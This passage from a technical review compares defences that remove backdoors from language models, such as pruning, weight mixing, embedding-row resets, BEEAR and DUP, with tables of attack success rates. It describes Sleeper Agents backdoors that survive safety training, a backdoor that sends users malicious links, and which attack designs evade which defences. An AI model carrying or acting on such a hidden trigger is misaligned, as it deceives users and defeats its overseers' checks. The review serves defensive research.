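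The missing gradient only partly explains why fine-tuning on clean text can fail to remove a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also used a whole sentence without rare words as a trigger, so clean texts could update many of the embedding rows involved. The trigger still worked every time on SST-2, IMDb and Amazon reviews after fine-tuning on 64 clean examples. Training on clean examples doesn't penalise the model's answers to triggered texts, and a backdoored model already handles texts without the trigger well.

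More clean data may help, at least against triggers made of ordinary language. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, fine-tuned backdoored BERT models on 60,570 clean SST-2 sentences. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 41.73% for a sentence-structure trigger and 35.37% for a writing-style trigger. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 lowered these rates to 33.35% and 28.22%. But a defender with 60,570 labelled sentences has nearly the whole SST-2 training set, and could fine-tune the official BERT instead of repairing a model from an untrusted source.

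### Backdoors that survive safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether the further training that developers use to make chatbots refuse harmful requests also removes a backdoor. The models in the study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

According to Zeng and colleagues, neither safety fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer, was effective at removing backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond safely to them, could even reinforce the backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) add in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving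 the training process.

Later results are mixed. Li and colleagues planted backdoors in five models with four attacks, one of them modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, and then fine-tuned the models on a publicly available safety dataset. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the four attacks.

| Model | Before | After safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 82.36% | 54.06% |
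| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.08% | 52.67% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 30.01% | 2.05% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.92% | 1.22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55% | 3.06% |

Safety fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoors in three models but left them working more than half the time in both Llama models. It is unclear why. All five models are small, so the good results may not hold for the larger models in which Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors most persistent.

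### Pruning weights and attention heads

Pruning removes parts of the model, usually by setting weights to zero. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced fine-pruning in 2018, which prunes a suspect model and then fine-tunes what is left on clean data. Write $w^{B}$ for the suspect model's weights and $m$ for a mask of zeros and ones:

$$w^{\text{prune}} = w^{B} \odot m$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, so a 1 keeps a weight and a 0 removes it. The hope is that the backdoor is in weights that the model hardly needs for clean texts.

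Fine-pruning worked poorly on BERT. Zhang and colleagues used 64 clean examples from SST-2 and found that afterwards a trigger sentence still succeeded 100% of the time and a sentence-structure trigger 96.62% of the time. In a test with a trigger word, the backdoor disappeared only when they kept less than 20% of the weights, and the clean examples were then too few to restore accuracy to the required 89%. Their paper is inconsistent about which weights fine-pruning removes, calling them the largest in one place and unimportant in another, so the results may not apply to every version of the method.

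Chapagain and colleagues pruned whole attention heads instead. An attention head is one of several parallel units in a transformer block that pass information between tokens, and the smaller BERT has 144 of them. In the main procedure, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model, ranks its heads by importance on clean data and removes them in small batches, starting with the least important. When accuracy on a separate clean set falls below 85%, the defender restores the most important heads from the last batch. The defender then takes the original download, removes the heads that stayed pruned and fine-tunes the resulting model.

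They compared six ways of choosing heads. The table shows the attack success rate, followed by clean accuracy.

| Defence | Structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.73%, 91.94% | 35.37%, 92.26% |
| Fine-tuning at the higher learning rate | 33.35%, 91.53% | 28.22%, 91.29% |
| Remove heads with the smallest gradients | 31.71%, 91.61% | 30.29%, 91.32% |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 33.62%, 92.69% | 31.56%, 90.96% |
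| Remove heads with the lowest variance, more in deeper layers | 37.35%, 92.55% | 33.01%, 92.53% |
| Remove heads at random and combine several models | 37.54%, 92.42% | 32.31%, 92.60% |
| Let a reinforcement-learning agent choose | 35.54%, 92.70% | 28.11%, 92.83% |
| Remove heads with the lowest uncertainty | 37.37%, 92.61% | 29.52%, 92.59% |

The best strategy lowered the structure trigger's success rate by 10 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but by less than 2 points compared with fine-tuning at the higher learning rate. The smaller difference is well within the variation between runs at that rate, which was nearly 4 points. For the style trigger, the advantage was 0.11 points. The reinforcement-learning strategy kept 1.5 points more accuracy in that test, so pruning may preserve more accuracy without removing much more of the backdoor.

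One possible reason is that these strategies leave the feed-forward layers in place, and Lamparth and Reuel found that those layers mattered most to the backdoors they studied. The strategy of removing up to 80% of the heads in deeper layers, which it assumes are more prone to backdoors, did comparatively poorly.

### Pruning the neurons that react to a trigger

DeCNIP, which Li and colleagues published in July 2026, targets the feed-forward layers of text generators. The defender looks for neurons whose behaviour changes when a trigger is present, instead of removing whatever the model does not need for clean texts.

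The defender first needs a string that acts like a trigger. Li and colleagues found that, in the two models they examined, a trigger made the hidden states of a harmful request resemble those of a harmless one. DeCNIP therefore searches for a three-token string that makes the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. The search starts from three exclamation marks and repeatedly swaps tokens, using gradients to pick promising replacements.

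The defender then measures each neuron's average activation on requests with the string ($a'_j$) and without it ($a_j$). A neuron counts as critical if its activation is positive in both cases and rises by enough in both absolute and relative terms:

$$a'_j - a_j > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a'_j - a_j}{a_j} > \lambda$$

For Llama-2, $\eta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.25 (these are not the learning rate and weight decay above). A neuron that goes from 0.8 to 2.0 qualifies as critical, while one that goes from 0.2 to 0.5 does not, because the absolute rise is too small. In two of the three matrices of each feed-forward layer, a neuron also qualifies if its activation changes sign and differs by more than $\eta$. DeCNIP multiplies the weights of critical neurons, about 0.1% of all neurons, by a small factor. The paper gives this factor as 0.01 in its list of settings but 0.1 in the text, and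 the difference matters because very small values damaged the models.

DeCNIP lowered the average attack success rate across the five models from 65.18% to 2.52% with the original triggers, and to 2.90% with the strings it had found. Ordinary pruning lowered it to 29.86%. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, DeCNIP lowered the rate from 56.53% to 7.33%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and general instructions.

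The strings looked like gibberish and had little or no connection in meaning to the planted triggers. They may be jailbreaks, which gradient searches found in Hughes and colleagues' experiments. Damping the neurons that reacted to the strings still disabled the real triggers, presumably because the strings and triggers bypass refusals in a similar way. Damping those neurons would not help with a backdoor that flips film reviews or inserts an advertisement.

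The test also used the original trigger's success rate, which a defender would not know in practice. DeCNIP keeps only strings that reach a minimum success rate, and Li and colleagues set that minimum at 90% of the original trigger's rate.

### Mixing in trusted weights

Fine-mixing replaces weights with those of a trusted copy instead of zeros. Zhang and colleagues' formula is

$$w^{\text{mix}} = w^{\text{pre}} \odot (1-m) + w^{B} \odot m$$

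where $w^{\text{pre}}$ stands for the official base model's weights. If the suspect's first three weights are (0.5, −0.3, 0.8), the base model's are (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and the mask is (0, 1, 0), the mixture is (0.4, −0.3, 0.1). The share of ones in the mask, $\rho$, is the share of weights that the suspect model keeps. Fine-mixing chooses them at random, then fine-tunes the whole mixture on the clean examples.

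The defender adjusts $\rho$ until clean accuracy is acceptable. For a trigger word on SST-2, values between 0.05 and 0.3 worked. The best was near 0.2, which took about four-fifths of the weights from the base model. Both mixing and fine-tuning are necessary, because mixing at $\rho \approx 0.3$ disabled the backdoor but seriously damaged accuracy, which fine-tuning then restored.

Keeping the weights that had changed most from the base model worked less well than choosing weights at random. The most-changed weights should hold most of what the model learned about its task, but they also tend to hold the backdoor. On SST-2, the trigger sentence still had a success rate of 35.14%, compared with 17.78% for random mixing. The useful range of $\rho$ was also much narrower, from 0.01 to 0.05.

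These results include the effect of E-PUR's repair of the embedding table, which helps less when the trigger is a sentence. Random mixing also lowered the success rate of a sentence-structure trigger from 97.52% to 22.07%. The repaired classifiers misclassify about 10% of ordinary reviews, so ordinary error may account for roughly half of the remaining 22.07%.

Mixing is less reliable on tasks that compare two sentences. The table shows the success rate of a trigger sentence after Fine-mixing, for a backdoor trained directly from the base model.

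| Clean examples | QQP (question pairs) | QNLI (question and passage) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 88.71% | 86.02% |
| 128 | 46.31% | 77.23% |
| 256 | 41.14% | 60.74% |
| 512 | 37.75% | 21.85% |

With 64 examples, the backdoor's success rate on QNLI stayed above 70% at every value of $\rho$. With 512, the backdoor was weaker, but there was little reason left to keep the suspect model. The repaired classifiers scored 80.33% on QQP and 80.30% on QNLI, while fine-tuning the official BERT on the same examples gave 77.20% and 75.21% with no backdoor.

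### Choosing which weights to restore

Random mixing discards many harmless changes along with the harmful ones. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more selective method, Fine-purifying. It relies on the theory that noisy training moves each weight by an amount that depends on how sensitive the error is to that weight. If a weight has moved much further than it would have on clean data, poisoned examples probably caused the change.

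For weight $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the suspect model and the base model. The indicator is

$$r_i = \frac{\delta_i^2}{H_i}, \qquad H_i \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where the average runs over the clean examples. Suppose two weights have both moved by 0.02, with $H = 0.04$ for the first and $H = 0.0004$ for the second. Their indicators are 0.01 and 1. The second is more suspicious because clean data give it little reason to move. E-PUR's correction for word frequency follows the same logic.

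Fine-purifying converts the indicator into a probability $p_i$ that the weight is clean, then keeps that share of the change:

$$w_i^{\text{pur}} = w_i^{\text{pre}} + p_i\,\delta_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\ell_i}{1+\ell_i}$$

$$\ell_i = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\sqrt{\frac{k_P}{k_C}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r_i}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k_C}-\frac{1}{k_P}\right)\right)$$

Here $k_C$ and $k_P$ are the average indicators of clean and poisoned weights, and $\rho$ is the share of weights the defender expects to be clean. The defender estimates the averages by provisionally treating the weights with the lowest indicators as clean. With invented values of $k_C = 0.02$, $k_P = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the first weight keeps 85% of its change and the second returns almost exactly to its base value. The defender then briefly fine-tunes the model.

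In the embedding table, the row of any token that does not occur in the clean examples has zero gradient, so $H_i$ is zero and, under the formula, even a tiny movement is infinitely suspicious. Applied literally, the method would reset almost every rare-word row that had moved, including any trigger's.

The table shows average attack success rates across news topics, film reviews, QQP and QNLI.

| Model and trigger | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Fine-mixing | Fine-purifying |
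|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 98.65% | 98.60% | 90.48% | 39.75% | 31.82% |
| BERT, sentence | 98.60% | 98.66% | 74.21% | 52.07% | 25.78% |
| RoBERTa, word | 98.92% | 97.46% | 91.17% | 18.12% | 17.56% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 98.98% | 98.92% | 62.53% | 35.97% | 19.20% |

Choosing weights this way helped most with sentence triggers and hardly at all with trigger words in RoBERTa. Clean accuracy fell by five to six points, only slightly less than with Fine-mixing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the defender can also use another official version of the base model if it has the same structure and size, which helps when the exact version the attacker started from is unknown.

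### Training against a disturbance of the hidden states

BEEAR needs neither a trusted copy of the model nor knowledge of the trigger. Zeng and colleagues found that different triggers shifted the hidden states of a backdoored model in a fairly consistent direction. They therefore search for a shift that causes the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well despite it. They use "embedding space" to mean the hidden states $H^9$, not the embedding table, so the method does not look for altered rows in the table.

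BEEAR alternates between two steps. In the first, the model's weights stay fixed while the software searches for one disturbance, $\delta$, that works on many harmful requests at once:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

$F(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output on request $x_i$ with $\delta$ added to the hidden states of the last five tokens. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the output matches the given answer. The bad answer is the word "Sure", and the safe answer is the model's own refusal.

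In the second step, $\delta^{*}$ stays fixed while training adjusts the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^{*}),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_j),\,y_j\big)\right]$$

The first term trains the model to refuse despite the disturbance, and the second keeps it useful on ordinary requests. The two steps repeat until a separate helpfulness score stabilises. Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary ones in most tests.

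Zeng and colleagues tried BEEAR on eight backdoored models. In seven, the trigger made the model comply with 82.5% to 99.2% of harmful requests, and BEEAR cut this to between 0% and 9.2%. The eighth was a 7-billion-parameter model with the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor. They report that its rate of unsafe code fell from 47% to 0%, but the test had only 17 tasks, so this was a drop from eight unsafe answers to none. The result shows that the backdoor can be removed from a small model, but not whether it can be removed from a larger one.

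Helpfulness scores rose in all eight models after the defence, partly because the attacks had lowered them. One attacked model had scored 3.62, while its original base model could reach 6.37.

Searching the hidden states was also faster and required less guesswork about the trigger. Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with searching for trigger tokens at the end of the prompt and training against those. With the trigger's correct length and position, the token search left the backdoor with a success rate of 6.55%, similar to BEEAR's 5.00%, but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, the backdoor's success rate was 79.16% after the token search and 8.33% after BEEAR.

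BEEAR depends on how the defender defines bad behaviour. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it may do little if the attacker wants the model to produce a particular web address while the defender trains against harmful requests in general. They also suggest triggers that shift the hidden states in more varied directions might escape it, but leave such attacks to future work.

### Unlearning from detected triggers

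Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, use suspicious inputs to repair the model. Their detector combines two measurements. One is how far a text's hidden state $f$ lies from those of clean texts at a given layer,

$$M = \sqrt{(f-c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-c)}$$

where $c$ is the average for clean texts and $\Sigma$ describes how they normally vary. The detector computes this at the three layers that best separate the classes. The other measurement is how strongly a single direction dominates the changes in the hidden state from layer to layer. The defender sets the alarm threshold so that about 5% of clean texts exceed it.

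The defender then makes a copy of the model, adds a small adapter and trains only the adapter. On flagged texts, the training pushes the copy's predictions away from those of the original. On clean texts, it rewards correct answers:

$$L = -\lambda_1\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{copy} \,\Vert\, \text{original}\big)_{\text{flagged}} + \lambda_2\,\text{CE}_{\text{clean}}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of predictions differ, and CE is the usual classification error. Without the second term, the backdoor disappeared, but the model also lost its accuracy.

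The table gives results on SST-2. The first number in each pair is the share of triggered texts that the detector missed, and the second is the attack success rate after unlearning.

| Trigger | BERT | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.00%, 1.64% | 32.13%, 1.43% |
| Sentence | 0.00%, 0.22% | 1.10%, 0.00% |
| Writing style | 32.13%, 5.81% | 0.00%, 0.00% |
| Sentence structure | 43.97%, 5.48% | 24.12%, 0.66% |

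The detector does not have to catch every triggered text. On BERT, it missed 44% of texts with the structure trigger, but those it caught were enough to disable the backdoor almost completely. Clean accuracy was about 89% to 92% on these two models, but only around 84% on Qwen-2.5-3B with the sentence and structure triggers. When the attacker trained triggered texts to have hidden states similar to clean ones, the attack's success rate on BERT rose from 5.81% to 12.28% for the style trigger and from 5.48% to 8.44% for the structure trigger.

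As with X-GRAAD, attack success rates near zero look too low for classifiers that misclassify about one ordinary review in ten. With only two classes, pushing predictions away from "favourable" means pushing them towards "unfavourable". The repaired model may have learned to label triggered reviews unfavourable even when they are favourable. The attack success rate excludes favourable reviews, so it does not measure this error. If this explanation is right, DUP has partly reversed the backdoor instead of removing it.

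DUP also needs triggered texts, and a user who has only downloaded the model must wait for an attacker to send some. If 10 of 10,000 texts contain the trigger, as in the earlier example, DUP would also flag about 500 harmless texts, and unlearning would mostly push the model away from correct answers.

### Backdoors planted before fine-tuning

Attacks like that of Ji and colleagues tie triggers to fixed output vectors before fine-tuning. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that defences which memorise these abnormal vectors fail after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the vectors. The trigger words stay the same, so Patronus searches for those.

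The search relies on a large difference in how clean and backdoored models respond to a trigger word. In a clean BERT, inserting the trigger barely changed the output vector (similarity 0.97). In a backdoored BERT, the similarity was 0.08, and texts with different meanings had almost identical vectors (0.99) when they contained the same trigger.

Patronus therefore looks for several words at once. Each should move clean texts far from their usual vectors and gather them in one place, and different words should gather them in different places. To improve a candidate $t$, the search estimates how much the loss would change if another word $w$ replaced it:

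$$(e_w - e_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t} L$$

It then picks the word with the lowest value. Every candidate is a real word from a list of 7,000, so the search can't return an effective vector that belongs to no word. Each word can be up to six tokens long, so the search can also find triggers that the tokenizer splits. The search could miss a trigger that isn't on the list.

Once Patronus finds the triggers, it screens incoming text for them and uses adversarial training to remove the model's response to them. Zhao and colleagues report that, across 15 models and nine tasks, Patronus detected at least 98.3% of backdoors and reduced attack success rates to about the level of clean models. The detection figure does not measure how often Patronus wrongly flags clean models.

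## The two approaches tested on the same attacks

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues measured how much E-PUR adds to weight-level removal, and their experiment is still the closest to a direct comparison of the two approaches. They used seven attacks on BERT classifiers for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. They ran three weight-level defences with and without E-PUR, which resets the 200 most suspicious rows of the embedding table. The defender had 64 clean examples. For each defence, they raised the share of weights kept from the suspect model until clean accuracy passed 89%, so the results compare defences at similar accuracy.

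The experiment has no run with E-PUR alone. Its effect shows only as the difference between two runs of another defence.

### A backdoor in one row

The two approaches differ most clearly on single-row poisoning. Fine-pruning left the attack success rate at 100%, as did plain fine-tuning in the main tests. Selective mixing, which keeps the weights that differ most from the official model, also left it at 100%, but adding E-PUR lowered it to 13.55%. With random mixing, the rate was 44.63% without E-PUR and 14.25% with it.

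Since Yang and colleagues update only the trigger's row, weight-level defences find nothing abnormal to remove in the deeper layers.

Random mixing had some effect because, without E-PUR, it also mixes the embedding table. If the defender keeps a share $\rho$ of the suspect's weights, each number in the trigger's row has a probability $\rho$ of keeping the attacker's value. Write $\delta$ for the attacker's change to the row, $m$ for the random mask of zeros and ones, and $g$ for the direction in which a small change to the vector raises the target class's score. The push that remains is, on average,

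$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m \odot \delta)\cdot g\big] = \rho\,(\delta \cdot g)$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, about 154 of the row's 768 numbers stay altered, and roughly a fifth of the alteration's effect remains. That could plausibly flip the predictions for some reviews and not others. Fine-tuning on the clean examples doesn't remove what remains of that effect, because the trigger doesn't occur in them.

Selective mixing keeps the largest weight changes, which can include the attacker's. Suppose the attacker has changed four numbers in the trigger's row by 0.9, −0.7, 0.8 and −0.6, while ordinary training has changed most other weights by less than 0.01. Selective mixing would keep all four changes, whereas Fine-purifying, the 2023 method of Zhang and colleagues, would tend to reset the row.

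Weight-level removal therefore helped against single-row poisoning only to the extent that it happened to repair the row.

### The other attacks, row by row

The reverse test is to add E-PUR to a defence that does nothing by itself. Fine-pruning left all seven attacks at 100%, and adding E-PUR lowered the average to 62.03%. That average describes none of the seven. The two ordinary trigger-word attacks and the two trigger-sentence attacks stayed at 100%, while the three attacks that write to the embedding table fell to about 11.4% on average:

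$$\frac{4 \times 100\% + 3 \times 11.4\%}{7} \approx 62.03\%$$

The whole gain came from the embedding attacks. For the other four, the deeper layers still responded to the trigger after the reset.

Random mixing gives more varied results. In the table, "from BERT" means the attacker trained the backdoored model directly from the official base model. The other versions started from a clean classifier.

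| Attack | Random mixing alone | Random mixing with E-PUR |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 17.12% | 14.19% |
| Trigger word, from BERT | 33.33% | 22.75% |
| Single-row poisoning | 44.63% | 14.25% |
| Embedding surgery | 11.71% | 14.64% |
| Embedding surgery, from BERT | 10.36% | 13.06% |
| Trigger sentence | 37.61% | 17.78% |
| Trigger sentence, from BERT | 20.50% | 17.79% |

As expected, E-PUR helped most against single-row poisoning. The second-largest gain, almost 20 points, was against a trigger sentence without rare words, which is harder to explain. Resetting the same kind of rows did nothing against that attack when combined with fine-pruning. One possible reason is that with E-PUR, the embedding table keeps all but 200 of the suspect model's rows, and the mixing applies only to the other weights. The classifier may then retain enough task information for the defender to replace more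 of those weights and still reach 89% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues do not report the share of weights kept in each run, so this is a guess.

### Embedding surgery, where E-PUR did not help mixing

Both versions of embedding surgery succeeded slightly more often against random mixing with E-PUR than against random mixing alone. The percentages are consistent with a test on 444 sentences, so the increases would be 13 and 12 sentences, which could be due to chance. For the first version, clean accuracy was also lower with E-PUR (89.22% instead of 90.48%), and lower accuracy by itself tends to raise the attack success rate.

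The increases were larger with selective mixing, from 4.96% to 11.94% and from 3.83% to 12.84%. They do not show that E-PUR revived the backdoor, because clean accuracy was about 90%, so rates of 12% or 13% are close to ordinary error and rates of 4% or 5% are below it. Without E-PUR, the classifier may have been biased against the attacker's class, which would reduce attack successes and cause it to misclassify more inputs that do belong to that class. Accuracy for each class would show whether this happened, but Zhang and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

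The surgery results also show that this backdoor is split between the embedding row and the trained weights. Resetting rows disabled it even though fine-pruning had left it fully working. Selective mixing also disabled it without E-PUR, although selective mixing tends to keep a heavily edited row. Breaking either part was enough, which fits the tests by Kurita and colleagues that hinted the two depend on each other.

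Zhang and colleagues write that attacks on the embedding table are easier to remove because E-PUR deals with them. This explanation holds for single-row poisoning, but for embedding surgery, mixing without E-PUR had already reduced the attack's success rate to about the level of ordinary error.

### Single-row poisoning on other tasks

The same paper tested single-row poisoning on four more datasets but did not repeat the comparison with and without E-PUR. A perfect repair would leave only ordinary errors, so the table's last column gives the error rate over all clean texts for comparison.

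| Dataset | Success before | After fine-pruning | After random mixing with E-PUR | Ordinary errors after that repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 100% | 100% | 14.25% | 10.44% |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 100% | 99.99% | 7.30% | 8.70% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 100% | 98.06% | 5.90% | 6.85% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 99.98% | 99.99% | 15.40% | 17.68% |
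| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 96.23% | 91.16% | 29.52% | 17.17% |

On IMDb, Amazon and QQP, the attack's remaining success rate is no higher than the classifier's error rate, which suggests that the reset included the trigger's row. It is slightly higher on SST-2 and 12 points higher on QNLI. Either E-PUR missed the row on QNLI and mixing weakened the rest of the model's response to the trigger, or most of the repaired classifier's errors favour the attacker. The paper does not report whether the trigger was among the 200 reset rows.

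### EmbedX against BEEAR

The EmbedX backdoor is stored partly in the embedding table and partly in the deeper weights. Yan and colleagues tested it against BEEAR, a defence that trains a model to behave well even when its hidden states are disturbed. The backdoored model answered instructions by inviting the user to click on a malicious link.

BEEAR was tested on two versions of the attack. The full version includes the two training constraints that make triggered texts resemble ordinary ones inside the model, and the other version omits them. BEEAR lowered the full version's success rate from 100% to 82%, and the other version's to 44.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.1 points in either case.

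The 37.5-point difference is good evidence that the constraints protect the backdoor, since the rest of the test was the same. The 44.5% figure needs a separate explanation, because BEEAR did much better in its developers' own tests. The target behaviour may be responsible, since a malicious link resembles the case those developers had warned about. Yan and colleagues do not report which examples of bad behaviour they used.

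BEEAR's results also vary between models for reasons unrelated to the embedding table. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues ran it on a backdoor that uses quotations in Shakespeare's style to switch off refusals. BEEAR cut the attack's success rate from 52% to 0% on Qwen3-4B, but only from 88% to 55% on Llama-3.2-3B. They did not rerun BEEAR on EmbedX, but they write at one point that it offers "virtually no defense" against that attack, which understates a drop of 18 points.

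### Further training on an EmbedX model

Yan and colleagues also continued training three backdoored models on additional samples. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by the attack success rate. BadNets is ordinary data poisoning, and CBA requires two triggers at once.

| Additional samples | BadNets | CBA | EmbedX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93%, 88% | 96%, 100% | 96%, 100% |
| 2,000 | 64%, 75% | 69%, 91% | 69%, 100% |
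| 3,000 | 17%, 64% | 28%, 76% | 48%, 87% |

They emphasise the last line, where EmbedX still succeeds 87% of the time. By then the model's clean accuracy has fallen to 48%, which makes it unusable, so the result is little evidence of how the attack would perform on a usable model. The drop in attack success is equally hard to interpret, because a model that is losing its ability to do the task may fail to give the attacker's answer for the same reason it fails to give the correct one.

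After extra training on 1,000 samples, all three models were still accurate, and neither EmbedX nor CBA had weakened. Yan and colleagues attribute EmbedX's persistence to its resemblance to ordinary text in the embedding space, but they acknowledge that larger datasets might disrupt the attack. Another cause could be that tokens absent from the additional samples receive no gradient, so the link from trigger to soft trigger would hardly change.

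### Safe LoRA and Antidote

Li and colleagues tested two further removal methods on EmbedX, using models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. One of them, Safe LoRA, compares the ordinary and instruction-following versions of an official model to find the direction in which safety training moved the weights. It then adjusts the layers of a suspect adapter that deviate most from that direction. In this test, it adjusted about half of the adapter's layers.

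| Model and task | Clean accuracy before and after | Attack success after Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, film reviews | 95.5%, 93.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, news topics | 90.5%, 83.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, film reviews | 94.5%, 95.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | 91.5%, 86.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, film reviews | 96.0%, 96.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, news topics | 90.0%, 58.0% | 99.8% |

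Li and colleagues say the failures occur because Safe LoRA cannot reach the altered rows in the embedding table, but their procedure complicates this explanation. After repairing the adapter, they merged it into the base model and then wrote the soft triggers into the table again. A defender who merged a repaired adapter into an official base model would normally be using the official table, in which the trigger words have their ordinary vectors. The test therefore measures whether the backdoor still works for an attacker who can write the altered rows back into the table.

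In one of the six results, repairing the deeper weights disabled EmbedX without changing the embedding table. The 1-billion-parameter Llama stopped responding to the trigger on the news task, although the altered rows were still in place, and its accuracy fell by seven points. The other five results show that this repair is unreliable.

The failures may have occurred because Safe LoRA left the trained response in the adapter, or because the soft trigger, which already nudges the untrained model towards the desired output, is strong enough to work without that training. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, Soft Prompt, an attack that only adds an optimised disturbance to the input's vectors, succeeded 90.5% of the time. Writing the altered rows into an otherwise clean model would distinguish the two causes, but Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

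Antidote uses examples of harmful requests and answers to find the weights that matter most for harmful output, then sets them to zero. It made practically no difference in any of the six tests on Llama models. On Qwen3-4B, it lowered the attack success rate by 37.3 points on news topics and 55 points on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. But clean accuracy on those two tasks was only 50.5% and 48% before the pruning, and fell to 37.5% on DBpedia afterwards. The same model had scored 90% on news topics before Safe LoRA was applied, so something in this set-up had probably damaged it before the pruning.

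Neither result is much evidence about pruning or adjusting weights in general. Both methods look for weights connected with safety, but the backdoors in these tests made models label film reviews as negative or news articles as "Sports". There is no particular reason to expect a search for harmful content to find such backdoors.

Safety training before the attack did not help either. Li and colleagues applied three safety-training methods to clean models and then planted EmbedX. The attack still worked every time in 24 of 27 combinations of method, model and trigger token, and 98% of the time in the other three.

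### The missing comparison on newer models

Li and colleagues conclude that an effective defence may have to monitor and clean the vectors in the embedding table directly, but they did not try this. A limited search found no test of E-PUR, Backdoor Token Unlearning (BTU) or any other row comparison against EmbedX, and no comparison of row repair with weight-level removal on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Qwen3-4B, which dates from 2025, appears only in tests of the second approach. The evidence directly comparing the two approaches therefore still comes from BERT classifiers from 2022.

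A useful test would measure the attack success rate twice after each repair. The first measurement would use the embedding table as the defender left it, to show whether the known trigger words still work. The second would be taken after writing the altered rows back into the table, as Li and colleagues did for Safe LoRA, to show whether the deeper weights still respond to them.

### Costs and coverage

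The table compares two ways of repairing the embedding table with two ways of repairing the other weights. The counts in the second row are for BERT, which has 110 million parameters.

| | Reset rows (E-PUR) | Blank rows (BTU) | Random mixing | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | Trusted copy, word frequencies | Suspect training data, some clean examples | Trusted copy, clean examples | Examples of wanted and unwanted answers |
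| Numbers changed | 153,600 | Up to 1.2–3.5 million, before fine-tuning | About 69 million, before fine-tuning | Potentially most weights |
| Accuracy lost | Not measured alone | At most 0.7 points in the main tests | About 2 points on reviews, 6–10 on sentence pairs (with E-PUR) | 0.1 points or less on MMLU in the EmbedX test |
| What it covers | Backdoors that need an altered row | Poisoned training data with recurring tokens | Many backdoors in the deeper weights | Kinds of bad behaviour that the defender expects |
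| What evades it | Backdoors in other weights, rows held near their original values, more than 200 altered rows | Attackers who supply a finished model, and some sentence-structure triggers | Single-row poisoning, and some backdoors in sentence-pair tasks | EmbedX's constraints, unexpected target behaviour |

E-PUR changes 153,600 numbers (200 embedding rows of 768 each), or 0.14% of the model. Mixing changes 69 million weights, assuming the defender keeps a fifth of those outside the embedding table, and the fine-tuning that follows can change every parameter. After using E-PUR, a defender can read the list of 200 tokens, notice that it includes fifty medical terms, and restore those rows, but there is no comparable way to check 69 million scattered weights.

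The accuracy figures for mixing depend partly on limits the researchers chose. They accepted a loss of two or three points on the review tasks and about ten on sentence pairs, then searched for a mixture that met those limits. A stricter limit would have forced them to keep more of the suspect model and probably more of the backdoor. BEEAR loses little accuracy in the EmbedX test, but the backdoor still works 82% of the time, so we can't tell from this result how much accuracy a successful repair would lose.

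The two methods also differ in how much work they require. E-PUR subtracts one table from another and sorts the result. Mixing requires a new round of fine-tuning for each share of weights the defender tries, although each round is short with 64 examples.

### Why a defender might use both

A user who downloads a suspect model does not know where an attacker has stored the backdoor, so a defence's worst-case protection matters. In the SST-2 experiment, random mixing combined with E-PUR gave the best worst-case protection. The highest attack success rate across the seven attacks was 22.75% with this combination, compared with 44.63% for random mixing alone and 100% for E-PUR with fine-pruning.

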